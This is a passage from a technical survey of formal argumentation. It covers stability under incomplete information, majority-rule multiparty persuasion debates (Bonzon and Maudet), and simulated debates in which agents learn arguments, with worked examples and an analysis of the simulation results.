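| preferred, credulous | NP | $\Pi_2^p$ | $\Sigma_2^p$ |
| preferred, sceptical | $\Pi_2^p$ | $\Pi_2^p$ | $\Sigma_3^p$ |

Each problem is complete for its class, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class. Problems in P have polynomial-time algorithms. Given the right hint, a verifier can check a "yes" answer to an NP problem, or a "no" answer to a coNP problem, in polynomial time. The classes $\Sigma_2^p$ and $\Pi_2^p$ are the counterparts of NP and coNP when the verifier can also consult a solver for NP problems, and $\Sigma_3^p$ is one level above $\Sigma_2^p$.

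Under grounded semantics, a single completion in which the argument is not accepted proves that its acceptance isn't stable. Such a completion is quick to check, but no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one when it exists unless P = NP. Under preferred semantics with sceptical acceptance, uncertainty does not move the problem into a higher complexity class, because deciding acceptance in one framework is already as hard as deciding stability.

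Testing a whole set of arguments is often easier. Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, note that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a given set is admissible, complete, grounded or stable in every completion, though not whether it is preferred. For example, if the arguments in the set are certain, admissibility can fail only if two members turn out to conflict or if an outside argument attacks a member without any certain attack in reply. An algorithm can check for each problem separately instead of searching all the completions.

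A group can show that every possible consensus has a preferred extension accepting the issue by finding one set that contains the issue and is admissible in all of them. Such a set may not exist even when every consensus has a preferred extension that accepts the issue, because different arguments may defend the issue in each consensus.

Approximate tests for stability can be good enough in practice. Mailly and Rossit took the idea of stability from earlier work on a system that constructs arguments from rules and observed facts. The algorithm in that earlier work runs in quadratic time and never classifies an unstable verdict as stable, but it misses some stable ones. A system for taking in reports of online trade fraud uses algorithms from this line of research to avoid unnecessary questions, and hundreds of people a day have used it since September 2019. When the algorithm misses a stable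 verdict, such a system only asks a few more questions than it needs to.

### Is faithfulness as harmless as it looks?

Pedersen and Dyrkolbotn regard faithfulness as a safe requirement that no reasonable group would want to abandon, but whether it is safe depends on what an agent's view contains.

Suppose first that an agent's attack relation contains only the attacks the agent has noticed so far. In the example where two agents both found Alex guilty before exchanging any arguments, the attacks $x_1 \to x_0$ and $x_2 \to x_1$ then count as contested. The second agent doesn't deny these attacks, but it has never heard of the alibi or the testimony. Like consensual expansion, faithfulness leaves out $x_3 \to x_2$, which neither agent has seen. Three of the four possible consensuses uphold the charge. The fourth clears Alex only because it omits the testimony's attack on the alibi.

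If the group introduces all four arguments and includes both contested attacks, it finds Alex guilty. This verdict is wrong, but it passes the test for stability because no uncertainty remains.

Agents can also discover arguments that none of them had before. In *An Inquiry Dialogue System*, Black and Hunter let two agents exchange facts and rules as well as finished arguments. In one of their dialogues, agent 2 has argued from $d$ to the conclusion $\neg a$. Agent 1 believes $e$, and agent 2 has the rule that $e$ implies $\neg d$. Together they can derive $\neg d$, which neither could do alone, and the new argument attacks the one agent 2 has already made. The discovery doesn't affect the outcome of this dialogue, because agent 2 also has a stronger belief that $e$ is false. Black and Hunter nevertheless hold that a good dialogue should find such joint arguments. They prove that their dialogues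 reach the same result as a single reasoner who holds both agents' beliefs and would therefore see the attack immediately.

Faithfulness is much easier to accept if an agent's view includes the attacks that the agent would recognise on seeing both arguments. The formal definition permits this, since it allows a view to cover every argument anyone might raise. Faithfulness then excludes only attacks that nobody would recognise. But it is also much harder to apply, because to list the possible consensuses in advance, an analyst would need to know how each agent will react to arguments it has never heard, including some that nobody has yet constructed.

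Even on this reading, the other half of faithfulness can cause trouble, because it requires the group to keep every attack that all members see at the start, including any that discussion shows to be mistaken. Suppose two jurors both think that the testimony contradicts the alibi, then notice that the witness saw Alex at eight, while the alibi begins at nine. The sensible response is to delete the attack, but faithfulness forbids this. Adding the difference in times as a new argument against the testimony would not help, because the group would then reject testimony that may be true.

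Faithfulness is thus a reasonable condition on the judgements agents hold after they have heard and discussed the arguments. If it is applied to the views they start with, it rules out some of the discoveries that people deliberate to make. To predict such discoveries, a model would need to include the content of the arguments. In *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues study stability and relevance in a formalism that includes this content. Arguments in ASPIC+ consist of premises and rules, which determine the attacks between them.

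## Public debate under majority rule

Faithfulness leaves a group free to settle each contested attack however it likes. Bonzon and Maudet (2011), in *On the Outcomes of Multiparty Persuasion*, study a stricter procedure, where a running majority vote decides each attack and agents vote only when it helps their side. Bonzon and Maudet had in mind online platforms where many users add to the same debate at different times, without coordinating. All agents know the same arguments but may differ on which arguments attack which. They use the grounded extension to judge both their private frameworks and the public one, and each agent wants the public verdict on the issue to match its own.

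### The rules of the debate

Agents who accept the issue form the PRO camp, and all others form the CON camp. The public framework starts with the issue alone, so the issue is accepted at first and CON moves first. An agent has two kinds of move:

- It can assert an attack that it sees, provided the target is already in the public framework. The attacker may be new.
- It can deny an attack that it doesn't see, once somebody has asserted it.

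An attack stands only while more agents have asserted it than denied it, so a tie removes it. A move counts only if it flips the public verdict on the issue in favour of the agent's camp. A central authority takes the first such move it receives, or picks one at random, then gives the turn to the other camp. No agent may vote twice on the same attack. The debate ends when the camp whose turn it is has no move that counts.

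### A debate that misses the merged outcome

The paper's first example has three agents and three arguments. The lecture slides *Playing with Argumentation* (Maudet, 2013) illustrate it with a story. The issue $c$ is a WikiLeaks report that the US army has a secret plan to retreat from Afghanistan. Argument $b$, from the *New York Times*, is that informed sources call the documents fake. Argument $a$, from Noam Chomsky, is that the media cannot be trusted on military matters.

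| | Attacks it sees | Why | Accepts $c$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | $a \to b$, $a \to c$ | trusts Chomsky most, counts WikiLeaks as media but trusts it more than the *Times* | no |
| Agent 2 | $a \to b$, $b \to c$ | trusts Chomsky over the *Times* and the *Times* over WikiLeaks, which it doesn't count as media | yes |
| Agent 3 | $b \to c$ | trusts the *Times* most and Chomsky not at all | no |

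A majority sees $a \to b$ and a majority sees $b \to c$, so the merged framework is the chain $a \to b \to c$, which accepts $c$. The debate can go as follows:

| Move | Camp | Agent | Vote | Public verdict on $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CON | 1 | asserts $a \to c$ | rejected |
| 2 | PRO | 2 | denies $a \to c$ | accepted |
| 3 | CON | 3 | asserts $b \to c$ | rejected |
| 4 | PRO | 2 | asserts $a \to b$ | accepted |
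| 5 | CON | 3 | denies $a \to b$ | rejected |

Agent 2 has now used its vote on $a \to b$, and it cannot deny $b \to c$ because its own view includes that attack. The debate ends with $c$ rejected, and no other order of moves would have prevented this.

Agent 1 could have restored $c$ with either of two votes. It agrees with agent 2 that $a$ attacks $b$, and asserting this would have restored that attack and, with it, $c$. It also rejects agent 3's claim that $b$ attacks $c$, and denying that attack would have restored $c$ too. But agent 1 is in the CON camp and gains nothing from either vote, because the debate already gives the verdict it wanted, even though that verdict rests on a newspaper report it doesn't believe.

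In his slides, Maudet calls this silence "manipulation". Bonzon and Maudet compare it to the strategic withholding of arguments studied in *Pareto Optimality in Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008), where agents choose which arguments to put forward but agree about the attacks. "Manipulation" is a little too strong, since the protocol would have refused agent 1's honest votes anyway for turning the verdict against its own camp.

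Two of the three agents reject $c$, so a direct vote on $c$ would have given the same verdict as the debate. The result is wrong only by the standard of the merged framework, which uses information that a vote on $c$ leaves out.

The larger camp doesn't always win. Suppose agent 1 sees only $b \to c$, agent 3 sees only $a \to c$, and agent 2 sees no attacks. Again two agents reject $c$ and one accepts it. Agent 1 asserts its attack and agent 2 denies it, and the tie removes the attack. Agent 3 then asserts its own attack, which agent 2 also denies. CON has no moves left, so $c$ is accepted. The two CON agents both want $c$ rejected, but they see different attacks, so agent 2 faces only one opponent on each attack. The debate's outcome matches that of the merged framework, which contains no attacks.

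Unlike the majority merge, this protocol can't overturn a verdict that all members share. If everyone accepts the issue, the CON camp is empty and the issue is accepted without debate. If everyone rejects it, any one of them can assert an attack on it, and nobody replies. Agents who agree for bad reasons therefore never find out. In Chen and Endriss's example, where three agents all accept Alex's alibi and the majority framework rejects it, the alibi would survive because nobody would have any reason to bring up the testimony.

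### Termination without agreement

Every debate under these rules terminates, because there are finitely many attacks and each agent can vote on each one only once. With $n$ agents and $m$ attacks that at least one agent sees, a debate has at most $nm$ moves. This limit is nine in the first example, and the debate above took five moves.

Termination says nothing about agreement, and in this model there is never any new agreement to be had. The votes change the public framework and leave the private ones as they were. Agent 2 still accepts $c$ at the end, and would say so if asked. Whenever both camps have members at the start, the debate therefore ends in a stall in the sense used throughout this report: nobody can move, and the agents disagree about the issue exactly as much as before. What the group gets is a public verdict that it can act on. (Models in which agents revise their own views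 as they listen behave quite differently.)

Outvoted agents may accept some outcomes more readily than others. Bonzon (2024), in *Interaction in Multiagent Systems*, describes later work on outcomes that are controversial because the votes on an attack were close or because the framework allows several conflicting extensions. The remedy studied is to add one more expert, chosen to make the outcome less controversial. An expert's vote counts for more on attacks between arguments in that expert's field.

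### Who controls an attack

Bonzon and Maudet predict a debate by asking which of its two camps, $X$ or $Y$, would prevail on each attack if both kept voting on it.

- $X$ has *constructive control* of an attack if more members of $X$ see it than members of $Y$ don't see it. Then $X$ can assert the attack again after every denial.
- $X$ has *destructive control* if at least as many members of $X$ don't see the attack as members of $Y$ see it. Then $X$ can deny it after every assertion. Equal numbers are enough because a tie removes the attack.

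For every attack, either $X$ has constructive control or $Y$ has destructive control, and never both, since the two conditions are exact opposites. One camp can have both kinds of control, however. In the first example, the agents' views give:

| Attack | CON can establish it | CON can remove it | In the merged framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a \to b$ | yes: agent 1 sees it, and agent 2 won't deny it | yes: agent 3 can cancel agent 2's vote | yes |
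| $b \to c$ | yes: agent 3 sees it, and agent 2 won't deny it | yes: agent 1 can cancel agent 2's vote | yes |
| $a \to c$ | no: agent 2 can cancel agent 1's vote | yes: nobody in PRO sees it | no |

CON has both kinds of control of $a \to b$ because its members disagree about that attack. This disagreement helps CON, which can have whichever member suits the moment speak while the other keeps quiet. Only a larger camp can have both kinds of control, since adding the two conditions shows that $X$ must have more members than $Y$.

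The *control graph* contains every attack that at least one agent sees, labelled with the camps that control it and whether each camp has an agent who could assert it. One can search this graph for a winning plan for CON. CON starts by attacking the issue with an attack over which it has constructive control. PRO may reply by attacking the attacker. CON can remove any reply over which PRO lacks constructive control. Against any other reply, CON needs a counterattack that it can establish in turn, and so on until PRO has no reply left that it can establish. Bonzon and Maudet call such a plan a *tree controlled by CON*, and prove that CON can win if one exists. In the first example the tree is just $b \to c$, since CON can remove the only reply, $a \to b$.

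If the control graph is a tree, with all paths leading to the issue and no argument attacking two others, CON is certain to win if and only if it has a controlled tree. On other graphs, CON sometimes wins without controlling even a single path to the issue, because it can gain control of an attack during the debate. A camp with a controlled tree can also lose on these graphs.

### Throwing away a winning position

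One of Bonzon and Maudet's examples, with five agents, shows how. The same thing can happen with three. Let the issue again be $c$, and suppose:

- agent 1 (CON) sees $a \to b$ and $d \to c$;
- agent 2 (CON) sees only $b \to c$;
- agent 3 (PRO) sees $a \to b$, $b \to c$ and $b \to d$.

CON has the same winning plan as before. Agent 2 asserts $b \to c$, agent 3 replies with $a \to b$, and agent 2 denies that. But suppose agent 1 speaks first:

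| Move | Camp | Agent | Vote | Public verdict on $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CON | 1 | asserts $d \to c$ | rejected |
| 2 | PRO | 3 | asserts $b \to d$ | accepted |
| 3 | CON | 1 | asserts $a \to b$ | rejected |
| 4 | PRO | 3 | denies $d \to c$ | accepted |

CON now has no move that changes the verdict. Asserting $b \to c$ doesn't change it while $a$ defeats $b$, and denying $a \to b$ doesn't change it while $b$ doesn't attack $c$. Agent 2 would have to do both, but the protocol accepts only single moves that flip the verdict. Even if it allowed both, agent 3 could still vote for $a \to b$. CON had the final say on that attack until agent 1 voted for it.

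The trouble arises because $a \to b$ helps both sides. It helps CON on the path through $d$, because it disables $b$, which was protecting $c$ from $d$, and it helps PRO on the direct path from $b$ to $c$. Bonzon and Maudet call such an attack a *switch*. At move 3, agent 1 used it for its short-term benefit and ruined a better line of play for its own camp.

A switch can deprive CON of its certain victory only if every tree that CON controls is open to such a switch, and CON's agents can reach the switches and play them. PRO must then be able to cut each path that made those moves attractive, by removing an attack on it, and CON must be unable to recover by attacking the argument it brought in. Bonzon and Maudet give conditions on the control graph that are sufficient for this. They do not give a complete description of who wins which debates, which they expect to be very hard to find. Some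 debates are *open*, meaning that an observer who knows everyone's private framework still cannot tell who will win.

### When the merged outcome is within reach

The debate could not reach the merged verdict in the first example, and whether it does in the example just given depends on who speaks first. The merged framework in this example is again $a \to b \to c$, so the debate happens to reach the merged verdict when CON blunders, but not when CON plays its best.

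Bonzon and Maudet prove that at least one possible debate reaches the merged verdict if *no camp has both kinds of control of any attack*. Suppose that PRO has constructive control of an attack. By assumption it doesn't also have destructive control, so CON must have constructive control. That gives two inequalities:

$$\text{PRO members who see it} > \text{CON members who don't},$$
$$\text{CON members who see it} > \text{PRO members who don't}.$$

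Adding them shows that more agents see the attack than don't, so it is in the merged framework. The same argument shows that if either camp has destructive control, so does the other, and the attack is not in the merged framework. Whoever needs an attack can then get the same result as a full vote on it, and neither camp can use a divided membership to avoid the majority's decision.

Only a larger camp can have both kinds of control, so the condition always holds when the camps are equal in size. An evenly split group can therefore always reach the merged verdict if its members make the right moves, but it may well not. Bonzon and Maudet give an example in which no camp has both kinds of control of any attack, but CON can still lose through the same mistake with a switch. The condition isn't necessary either, because a camp with both kinds of control may want the merged verdict.

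### Piling on votes

Under the original rules, a second vote for an attack that already stands is pointless because it doesn't change whether the attack stands. Bonzon and Maudet consider *reinforcement* moves, which use extra votes to secure an important attack, and *weakening* moves, which reduce support for an attack without yet removing it. They show that any final public framework with which a camp wins by reinforcing could also have been reached without reinforcement, and that reinforcing can make a camp lose a debate it would otherwise have won.

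In one example, four PRO agents and two CON agents debate the issue $a$. CON asserts $b \to a$. One PRO agent replies with $c \to b$, and another also votes for it, for safety. CON then asserts $d \to c$, so PRO removes $b \to a$. When CON tries a new attack, $e \to a$, PRO needs $b$ to defend $a$ and asserts $b \to e$. CON answers with $f \to d$, which reinstates $c$, and $c$ defeats $b$. If only one agent had voted for $c \to b$, PRO could now remove that attack and win, but the second vote prevents this.

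The paper's lesson is to "wait and see", because agents who don't coordinate can't know which attacks they will need later, and every vote commits them. The analysis also assumes a verdict that is either in or out. *Regulating Multiparty Persuasion with Bipolar Arguments* informally discusses debates with support relations and gradual strengths, where "relevance" can be defined in several ways, each leading to a different protocol. For instance, a move could count as relevant if it raised the issue's strength at all, or only if it pushed the strength past some threshold.

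### Strategies in simulated debates

Experiments are needed to show how often any of this matters. In *Empirical Evaluation of Strategies for Multiparty Argumentative Debates*, Kontarinis, Bonzon and colleagues simulated debates among ten agents over 20 arguments. Most attacks were fixed and shared by all agents, but ten were open to dispute, and each agent saw each of those ten with probability one half. Agents took turns in a fixed order and could pass. An agent's vote on an attack carried more or less weight depending on its expertise, so a single vote was not always enough to change whether the attack held.

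The strategies build on *target sets*. A target set is a smallest bundle of changes to the public framework that would give a camp the verdict it wants, in the sense that no part of the bundle would do. When CON was stuck in the three-agent example, adding $b \to c$ and removing $a \to b$ formed a target set of two changes. The main strategies were:

- *Strategy 1*, the original rule: vote only if the vote flips the verdict on the issue.
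- *Strategy 2*: vote on any attack in a target set if the vote changes whether that attack stands.
- *Strategy 3*: vote on any attack in a target set, even if the vote changes nothing yet.
- *Strategy 4*: like strategy 3, but when winning, reinforce the attacks that the other camp would need to change.

There was also a random strategy, in which agents who were losing voted on any attack they could.

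Kontarinis, Bonzon and colleagues state in *On the Use of Target Sets for Move Selection in Multi-Agent Debates* that changes outside every target set never bring the goal closer, because each target set afterwards contains one of the old ones and so takes at least as many changes to carry out. But a move can also help by provoking a bad reply. In one four-agent example, PRO loses if everyone sticks to target sets. It wins if one of its members first makes sure that $b$ defeats $d$ and then asserts $d \to c$, an attack on PRO's own issue. A CON agent replies by asserting $a \to b$, a switch. PRO then removes $d \to c$, and CON is trapped much as agent 1 trapped its own camp above. So playing within target sets isn't always the best response, even to opponents who do the same.

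Kontarinis and colleagues ran 72,900 debates. When one camp had eight or nine of the ten agents it nearly always won, so they concentrated on those where each camp had at least three. The main results there were:

| | Agreement with the merged verdict |
|---|---|
| both camps vote at random | 97.6% |
| both camps use strategy 3 or 4 | 88% |
| PRO uses strategy 1, CON uses strategy 4 | 66% (the lowest) |

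Random voting came closest to the merged verdict because agents cast far more votes, including ones that hurt their own side, which amounts to disclosing nearly everything. But debates typically took about ten times as many rounds when one camp voted at random, for example 250 instead of 25. Debates with target sets agreed with the majority of private verdicts about 85% of the time for most pairs of strategies.

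Strategy also affected who won. PRO won 75% of debates when it used strategy 4 against strategy 1, and 38% when the roles were reversed. When both camps used strategy 1, debates were short, and nearly 95% had the same winner as when both used the most selective version of strategy 3. Strategy 1 therefore works quite well if everyone follows it, but each camp has a reason to abandon it, and the gap between public and merged verdicts is widest when only one does. Kontarinis and colleagues suggest that a central authority would have to keep both camps to a simple strategy.

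The success of strategy 4 is compatible with the warning against reinforcement, because the theorem is about which outcomes are *possible* and the simulation is about how often they occur. The opponents also differ. In the theorem, the other camp can weaken a reinforced attack one vote at a time. An agent using strategy 1 can't do this because it votes only when a single vote flips the issue, so one or two extra votes are enough to protect an attack from it.

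Differences of a few percentage points may not mean much, because the closely contested debates came from only 50 randomly generated configurations, each replayed many times. PRO also won more often overall, which Kontarinis and colleagues attribute to the random graphs. The simulated agents chose their attacks independently, so members of the same camp had little in common beyond the verdict. Real camps often share their reasons too, which would leave them fewer internal disagreements to exploit and make one member less likely to undo another's work.

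## Agents who learn arguments during a debate

In Bonzon and Maudet's debates, agents vote on attacks but never change their minds. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues study agents who can change theirs by learning the arguments that others put forward. These agents disagree only because they know different arguments, so if they shared and learned all of them, they would all give the issue the same score. But they speak only when it suits them, and they may ignore what they hear.

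### The rules

Agent $k$ knows the issue and some of the other arguments in the "universe" graph of all relevant arguments, and the h-categoriser turns its private framework into a private score $V_k$ for the issue. The public framework at first contains only the issue, so the public score $V_P$ starts at 1. The agent's *dissatisfaction* is the distance between the two scores,

$$d_k = |V_P - V_k|,$$

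and the agent is comfortable when $d_k$ is no larger than its tolerance $c$, so that the public score lies in its comfort zone.

All agents move at the same time. A move adds one argument to the public framework, together with all attacks between it and the arguments already there. The new argument must attack a public argument that the speaker also knows. An uncomfortable agent may play any argument that would bring the public score closer to its own. A comfortable agent may play any argument that would keep the public score inside its comfort zone. Each agent picks at random among its permitted arguments and passes if it has none. After each round, agents may learn arguments that others have just played. The debate ends when everyone passes. Every earlier round adds at least one argument, so there can't be more rounds than arguments.

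Nobody can withdraw an argument, so an agent who thinks the issue's public score is too low has to attack an argument that is lowering it. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues show that when the attacks form a tree, adding an argument raises the issue's score if its target is an odd number of steps from the issue, as a direct attacker is, and lowers the score if its target is the issue itself or an even number of steps away. The effect reverses at each step because strengthening an attacker weakens its target.

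The size of the effect is harder to predict. An issue with one attacker of strength $x$ has strength $1/(1+x)$. If the attacker's strength falls from 1 to 0.9, the issue's strength rises from 0.5 to 0.526. If the attacker's strength rises from 0.1 to 0.19, a slightly smaller change, the issue's strength falls from 0.909 to 0.840. Because the function is steeper near zero, an argument that slightly strengthens a weak attacker can change the issue's strength more than one that weakens a strong attacker.

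### Which arguments an agent learns

The learning rule represents confirmation bias, the tendency to prefer information that fits what one already believes. Suppose somebody has just played $x$, and let $V_{P \setminus x}$ be the public score with $x$ left out. An agent who doesn't know $x$ learns it with probability

$$\begin{cases} p_{\text{favour}} & \text{if } |V_{P \setminus x} - V_k| \ge d_k,\\ p_{\text{against}} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

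where $p_{\text{against}} \le p_{\text{favour}}$. An argument is thus favourable to an agent if the public score would be at least as far from the agent's own without it.

In the paper's illustration, $a$, $b$ and $c$ attack the issue, $d$ attacks $a$, and $e$ attacks $b$. An agent who knows only the issue and $a$ has a private score of 0.5. Somebody has just played $c$, $d$ and $e$, which makes the public score $1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1/3$. Removing either $d$ or $e$ alone would lower the public score to about 0.286, further from 0.5, so both are favourable to the agent. Removing $c$ alone would raise it to exactly 0.5, so $c$ is unfavourable.

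A favourable argument need not leave the agent any happier, though. If the agent learns $d$, its private score rises to $1/(1+0.5) = 2/3$, and its dissatisfaction doubles from 1/6 to 1/3. If it learns $c$, its private score falls to 1/3 and its dissatisfaction disappears. The bias therefore steers this agent away from the one argument that would have reconciled it with the public score. (Learning $e$ alone changes nothing, because the agent doesn't know $b$.)

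### A debate that ends with everything said

The paper's main example has two agents and four arguments besides the issue. Arguments $a$ and $b$ attack the issue, and $c$ and $d$ attack $a$. Agent 1 knows $a$, $c$ and $d$. In its framework $a$ has strength $1/(1+1+1) = 1/3$, so the issue scores $1/(1+1/3) = 0.75$. Agent 2 knows $b$ and $d$. Since it hasn't heard of $a$, $d$ has nothing to attack, and the issue scores $1/(1+1) = 0.5$. Both agents have a tolerance of 0.05. Agent 1 is stubborn ($p_{\text{favour}} = 0.3$, $p_{\text{against}} = 0.1$) and agent 2 is more open ($0.7$ and $0.3$). One possible debate is:

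| Round | Agent 1 plays | Agent 2 plays | Public score | Agent 1's score | Agent 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | $a$ | $b$ | 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.4 (learns $a$) |
| 2 | $d$ | $d$ | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 3 | $c$ | passes | 3/7 ≈ 0.429 | 0.75 | 0.4 |

In round 1 the agents overshoot. Either argument alone would have put the public score at 0.5, but together they push it below both private scores. When agent 2 learns $a$, its knowledge of $d$ becomes relevant, and its private score changes to $1/(1+0.5+1) = 0.4$. In round 2 either $c$ or $d$ would serve agent 1, which happens to pick the same argument as agent 2. In round 3 it plays $c$, which weakens $a$ further and gives the final score

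$$\frac{1}{1 + \tfrac13 + 1} = \frac37.$$

Agent 2 is comfortable with this, at a distance of 0.029. Agent 1 is 0.321 away and has no arguments left to add. The debate has stalled even though the public framework contains every argument in the universe graph. Agent 1 heard $b$ but didn't learn it. If it had, its private score would also have been 3/7.

Some details of the example don't quite follow the rules. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues describe $a$ as favourable to agent 2, but without $a$ the public score after round 1 would have been 0.5, equal to agent 2's own score at the time. So $a$ is unfavourable to agent 2, which learns it with probability 0.3, not 0.7. For the same reason, $b$ is unfavourable to agent 1, which had only a 0.1 probability of learning it.

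Agent 1's opening move also depends on the rule for ties. Agent 1 expects the move to shift the public score from 0.25 above its own score to 0.25 below, which is no closer. If a move had to bring the public score strictly closer, agent 1 would pass, agent 2 would play $b$, and the debate would end at 0.5 without anyone playing $a$, $c$ or $d$.

### Evidence that never comes up

An agent who refuses to learn an argument can't answer it either, and this can keep evidence out of the debate. In the earlier example, two agents agreed that Alex was guilty before either had heard the other's evidence. One knows the charge, the alibi and the testimony against the alibi, and scores the charge at 2/3. The other knows only the charge and that the witness is unreliable, and scores the charge at 1. The public score starts at 1, which differs from the first agent's score by more than the tolerance of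 0.05, so that agent has a reason to speak. It plays the alibi, which lowers the public score to 0.5, and then the testimony, which raises it to 2/3.

The second agent can mention the witness's unreliability only if it has learned the testimony, and it will want to only if it has also learned the alibi. The alibi is unfavourable to the agent, and learning it lowers the agent's private score to 0.5, which makes the testimony unfavourable too. With $p_{\text{against}} = 0.3$, the agent learns both with probability 0.09. In the other 91% of debates, nobody mentions that the witness is unreliable, and the public score stays at 2/3.

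### Agreeing for different reasons

Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues show that learning an argument can move agents' scores further apart, even though it makes their frameworks more alike. Suppose one agent knows that $a$ and $b$ attack the issue, $d$ attacks $a$, and $e$ attacks $b$. Its private score is $1/(1+0.5+0.5) = 0.5$. A second agent knows only $a$, and its score is also 0.5. If the second agent learns $d$, its score rises to 2/3, and the gap between the two scores grows from 0 to 1/6.

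The second agent could learn any combination of the three arguments it lacks:

| Learns | Private score |
|---|---|
| only $e$ | 0.5 |
| only $b$ | 0.333 |
| $d$, or $d$ and $e$ | 0.667 |
| $b$ and $d$, or $b$ and $e$ | 0.4 |
| $b$, $d$ and $e$ | 0.5 |

Once it has learned $b$ or $d$, it agrees with the first agent again only when it has learned all three. The chain of arguments about Alex, where the verdict kept flipping, had the same difficulty, but here the agents start in exact agreement.

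A tolerant agent can even cause private scores to diverge after the group has reached agreement. Suppose both agents open with $a$. The public score is then 0.5, which matches both private scores. With a tolerance of 0.1, both must pass and the debate ends. With a tolerance of 0.2, the first agent may play $d$, because a public score of 2/3 would still be within its tolerance. If the second agent learns $d$, the two private scores differ for the first time, but neither agent objects because the public score is within tolerance for both.

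### Letting agents vote on arguments

In the basic protocol an argument counts in full once somebody has played it, whether one agent knows it or all of them do. Online platforms often let users vote, so Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues add votes in a second version. After each round, and after learning, every agent votes for the new arguments it knows and against those it doesn't. If $m(x)$ is the number of votes for $x$ minus the number against, divided by the total, the argument gets the weight

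$$w(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2.5\, m(x)}}.$$

The weight $w(x)$ is about 0.92 if everyone votes for the argument, 0.5 if the votes are evenly split, and 0.08 if everyone votes against it. It is kept above zero so that trolls can't erase an argument by voting it down. In the h-categoriser, $w(x)$ replaces the 1 in the numerator. The issue keeps a weight of 1.

These agents vote honestly, even when a vote moves the public score away from their own. In the example, agent 2 does this by voting for $d$ when agent 1 plays it, whereas Bonzon and Maudet's agents would have said nothing.

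With the same two agents, and agent 2 again learning $a$, the debate starts as before. Both agents now vote for $a$ and split over $b$, so the public score after round 1 is $1/(1 + 0.92 + 0.5) \approx 0.41$. Agent 2 stops because this is close enough to its own score of 0.4. Agent 1 then plays $d$ and $c$, which raise the public score to 0.51 and then 0.53. Agent 2 is no longer comfortable, but it has no unused arguments, so this time the debate ends with neither agent satisfied. Their average dissatisfaction is 0.175, the same as without votes, because the final public score lies between the two private scores in both cases. Voting only shifted some of the dissatisfaction from agent 1 to agent 2.

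The same weights define a merged framework, which is the benchmark for both versions. It contains the arguments from all private frameworks, and each agent counts as voting for the arguments it knows and against the rest. An argument known to only one of seven agents therefore gets a weight of about 0.14, however good it is. When Coste-Marquis and colleagues merged frameworks, they avoided penalizing little-known arguments in this way by not letting agents vote on attacks involving arguments they had never heard of. Another possible benchmark is the score of the universe graph, which a fully informed agent would reach. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues define this score but do not test whether debates get close to it.

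### What the simulations found

The interplay of speaking and learning is difficult to analyse mathematically, so Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues tested six expectations by simulation. For each one they ran 1,000 debates with seven agents and 20 arguments, and calculated the correlation between two quantities:

| Expectation | Quantities compared | Without votes | With votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| more learning brings the outcome closer to the merged score | learning probability; distance between final public score and merged score | −0.55 | −0.06 |
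| flexible agents are more satisfied | size of comfort zone; number of comfortable agents | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| open-minded agents are more satisfied | learning probability; average dissatisfaction | −0.70 | −0.53 |
| there is strength in numbers | number of agents who start with identical frameworks; their average dissatisfaction | −0.29 | −0.24 |
| knowledge is power | number of arguments an agent knows at the start; its final dissatisfaction | −0.41 | −0.41 |
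| more learning brings private scores together | learning probability; standard deviation of final private scores | −0.67 | −0.62 |

The last row is the most relevant to whether agents come to agree. In these debates, learning usually brought the group's private scores closer together, although it can drive two agents apart. A correlation of −0.67 means that the learning probability accounts for about 45% of the variation in the spread of scores (the square of the correlation), so many debates could still depart from this pattern.

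The result about comfort zones is less informative, because widening everyone's zone makes more agents comfortable even if the debate goes exactly as before. The result about open minds applies to groups, because the simulations varied the learning probability of the whole group and measured its average dissatisfaction. Groups of good learners ended up more satisfied, but the simulations don't show whether one open-minded agent among stubborn ones would benefit too.

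The size of a group turned out to be only weakly correlated with its influence. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues explain that the public framework doesn't record how many agents back an argument, so a crowd of identical, ignorant agents has no more influence than one of them. This is true of the basic protocol, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was slightly weaker with voting, which does count supporters.

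Two of the figures for the voting version need checking. The correlation for knowledge and its p-value are identical to the last digit in both versions, which suggests a copying error. The p-value for open minds is far too small for a correlation of −0.53 in 1,000 debates. It would fit a correlation of about −0.74, or one of −0.53 in more than twice as many debates.

### Why voting breaks the link with the merged score

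The biggest change is in the first row. Without votes, groups that learned more ended up closer to the merged score, but with votes the correlation is close to zero and is not significant by the paper's own test. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues suggest that the correlation depended on the public framework being unweighted. Once votes give it weights, the public framework is a kind of merged framework too, and they see no clear reason why two weighted frameworks should converge as well as a weighted and an unweighted one do.

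The two-agent example suggests a more specific explanation. The paper recalculates the merged score whenever an agent learns an argument. The formula gives 0.586 at the start (the paper prints 0.6277) and 0.532 after agent 2 learns $a$, and it would give 0.445 if both agents had learned every argument. If the agents play the same arguments, the final public score without votes is 3/7, or 0.429, in all three cases. Learning therefore shrinks the distance between the two scores from 0.157 to 0.103 and then to 0.016 without changing the outcome of the debate. It does so by raising the weights in the merged framework towards 0.92, close to the full weight that arguments have in the unweighted public framework.

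Voting removes this effect because an agent votes on an argument just after its chance to learn it. The vote therefore reflects what the agent has learned, and each public argument has the same weight in both frameworks. Only arguments that nobody has played can cause a difference. In the example the agents play everything, and the public and merged scores are both 0.53. If the simulations calculated the merged score in the same way, the distance may be small whether or not agents learn much, so the change in correlation from −0.55 to −0.06 doesn't mean that voting takes debates further from the merged score. The average distance would show whether it does, but the paper gives only correlations.

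### What the results depend on

Each simulated debate used a random tree in which every argument attacks exactly one other and every chain of attacks leads to the issue. With 20 arguments, the issue has about two direct attackers on average. Each agent started with a random selection of 2 to 20 arguments. A typical agent therefore knew more than half of the 20 at the start, and fewer than 1% of arguments were unknown to all seven agents. The simulations therefore test how well a group spreads arguments that some members already know, and can't show what happens when the whole group has overlooked one.

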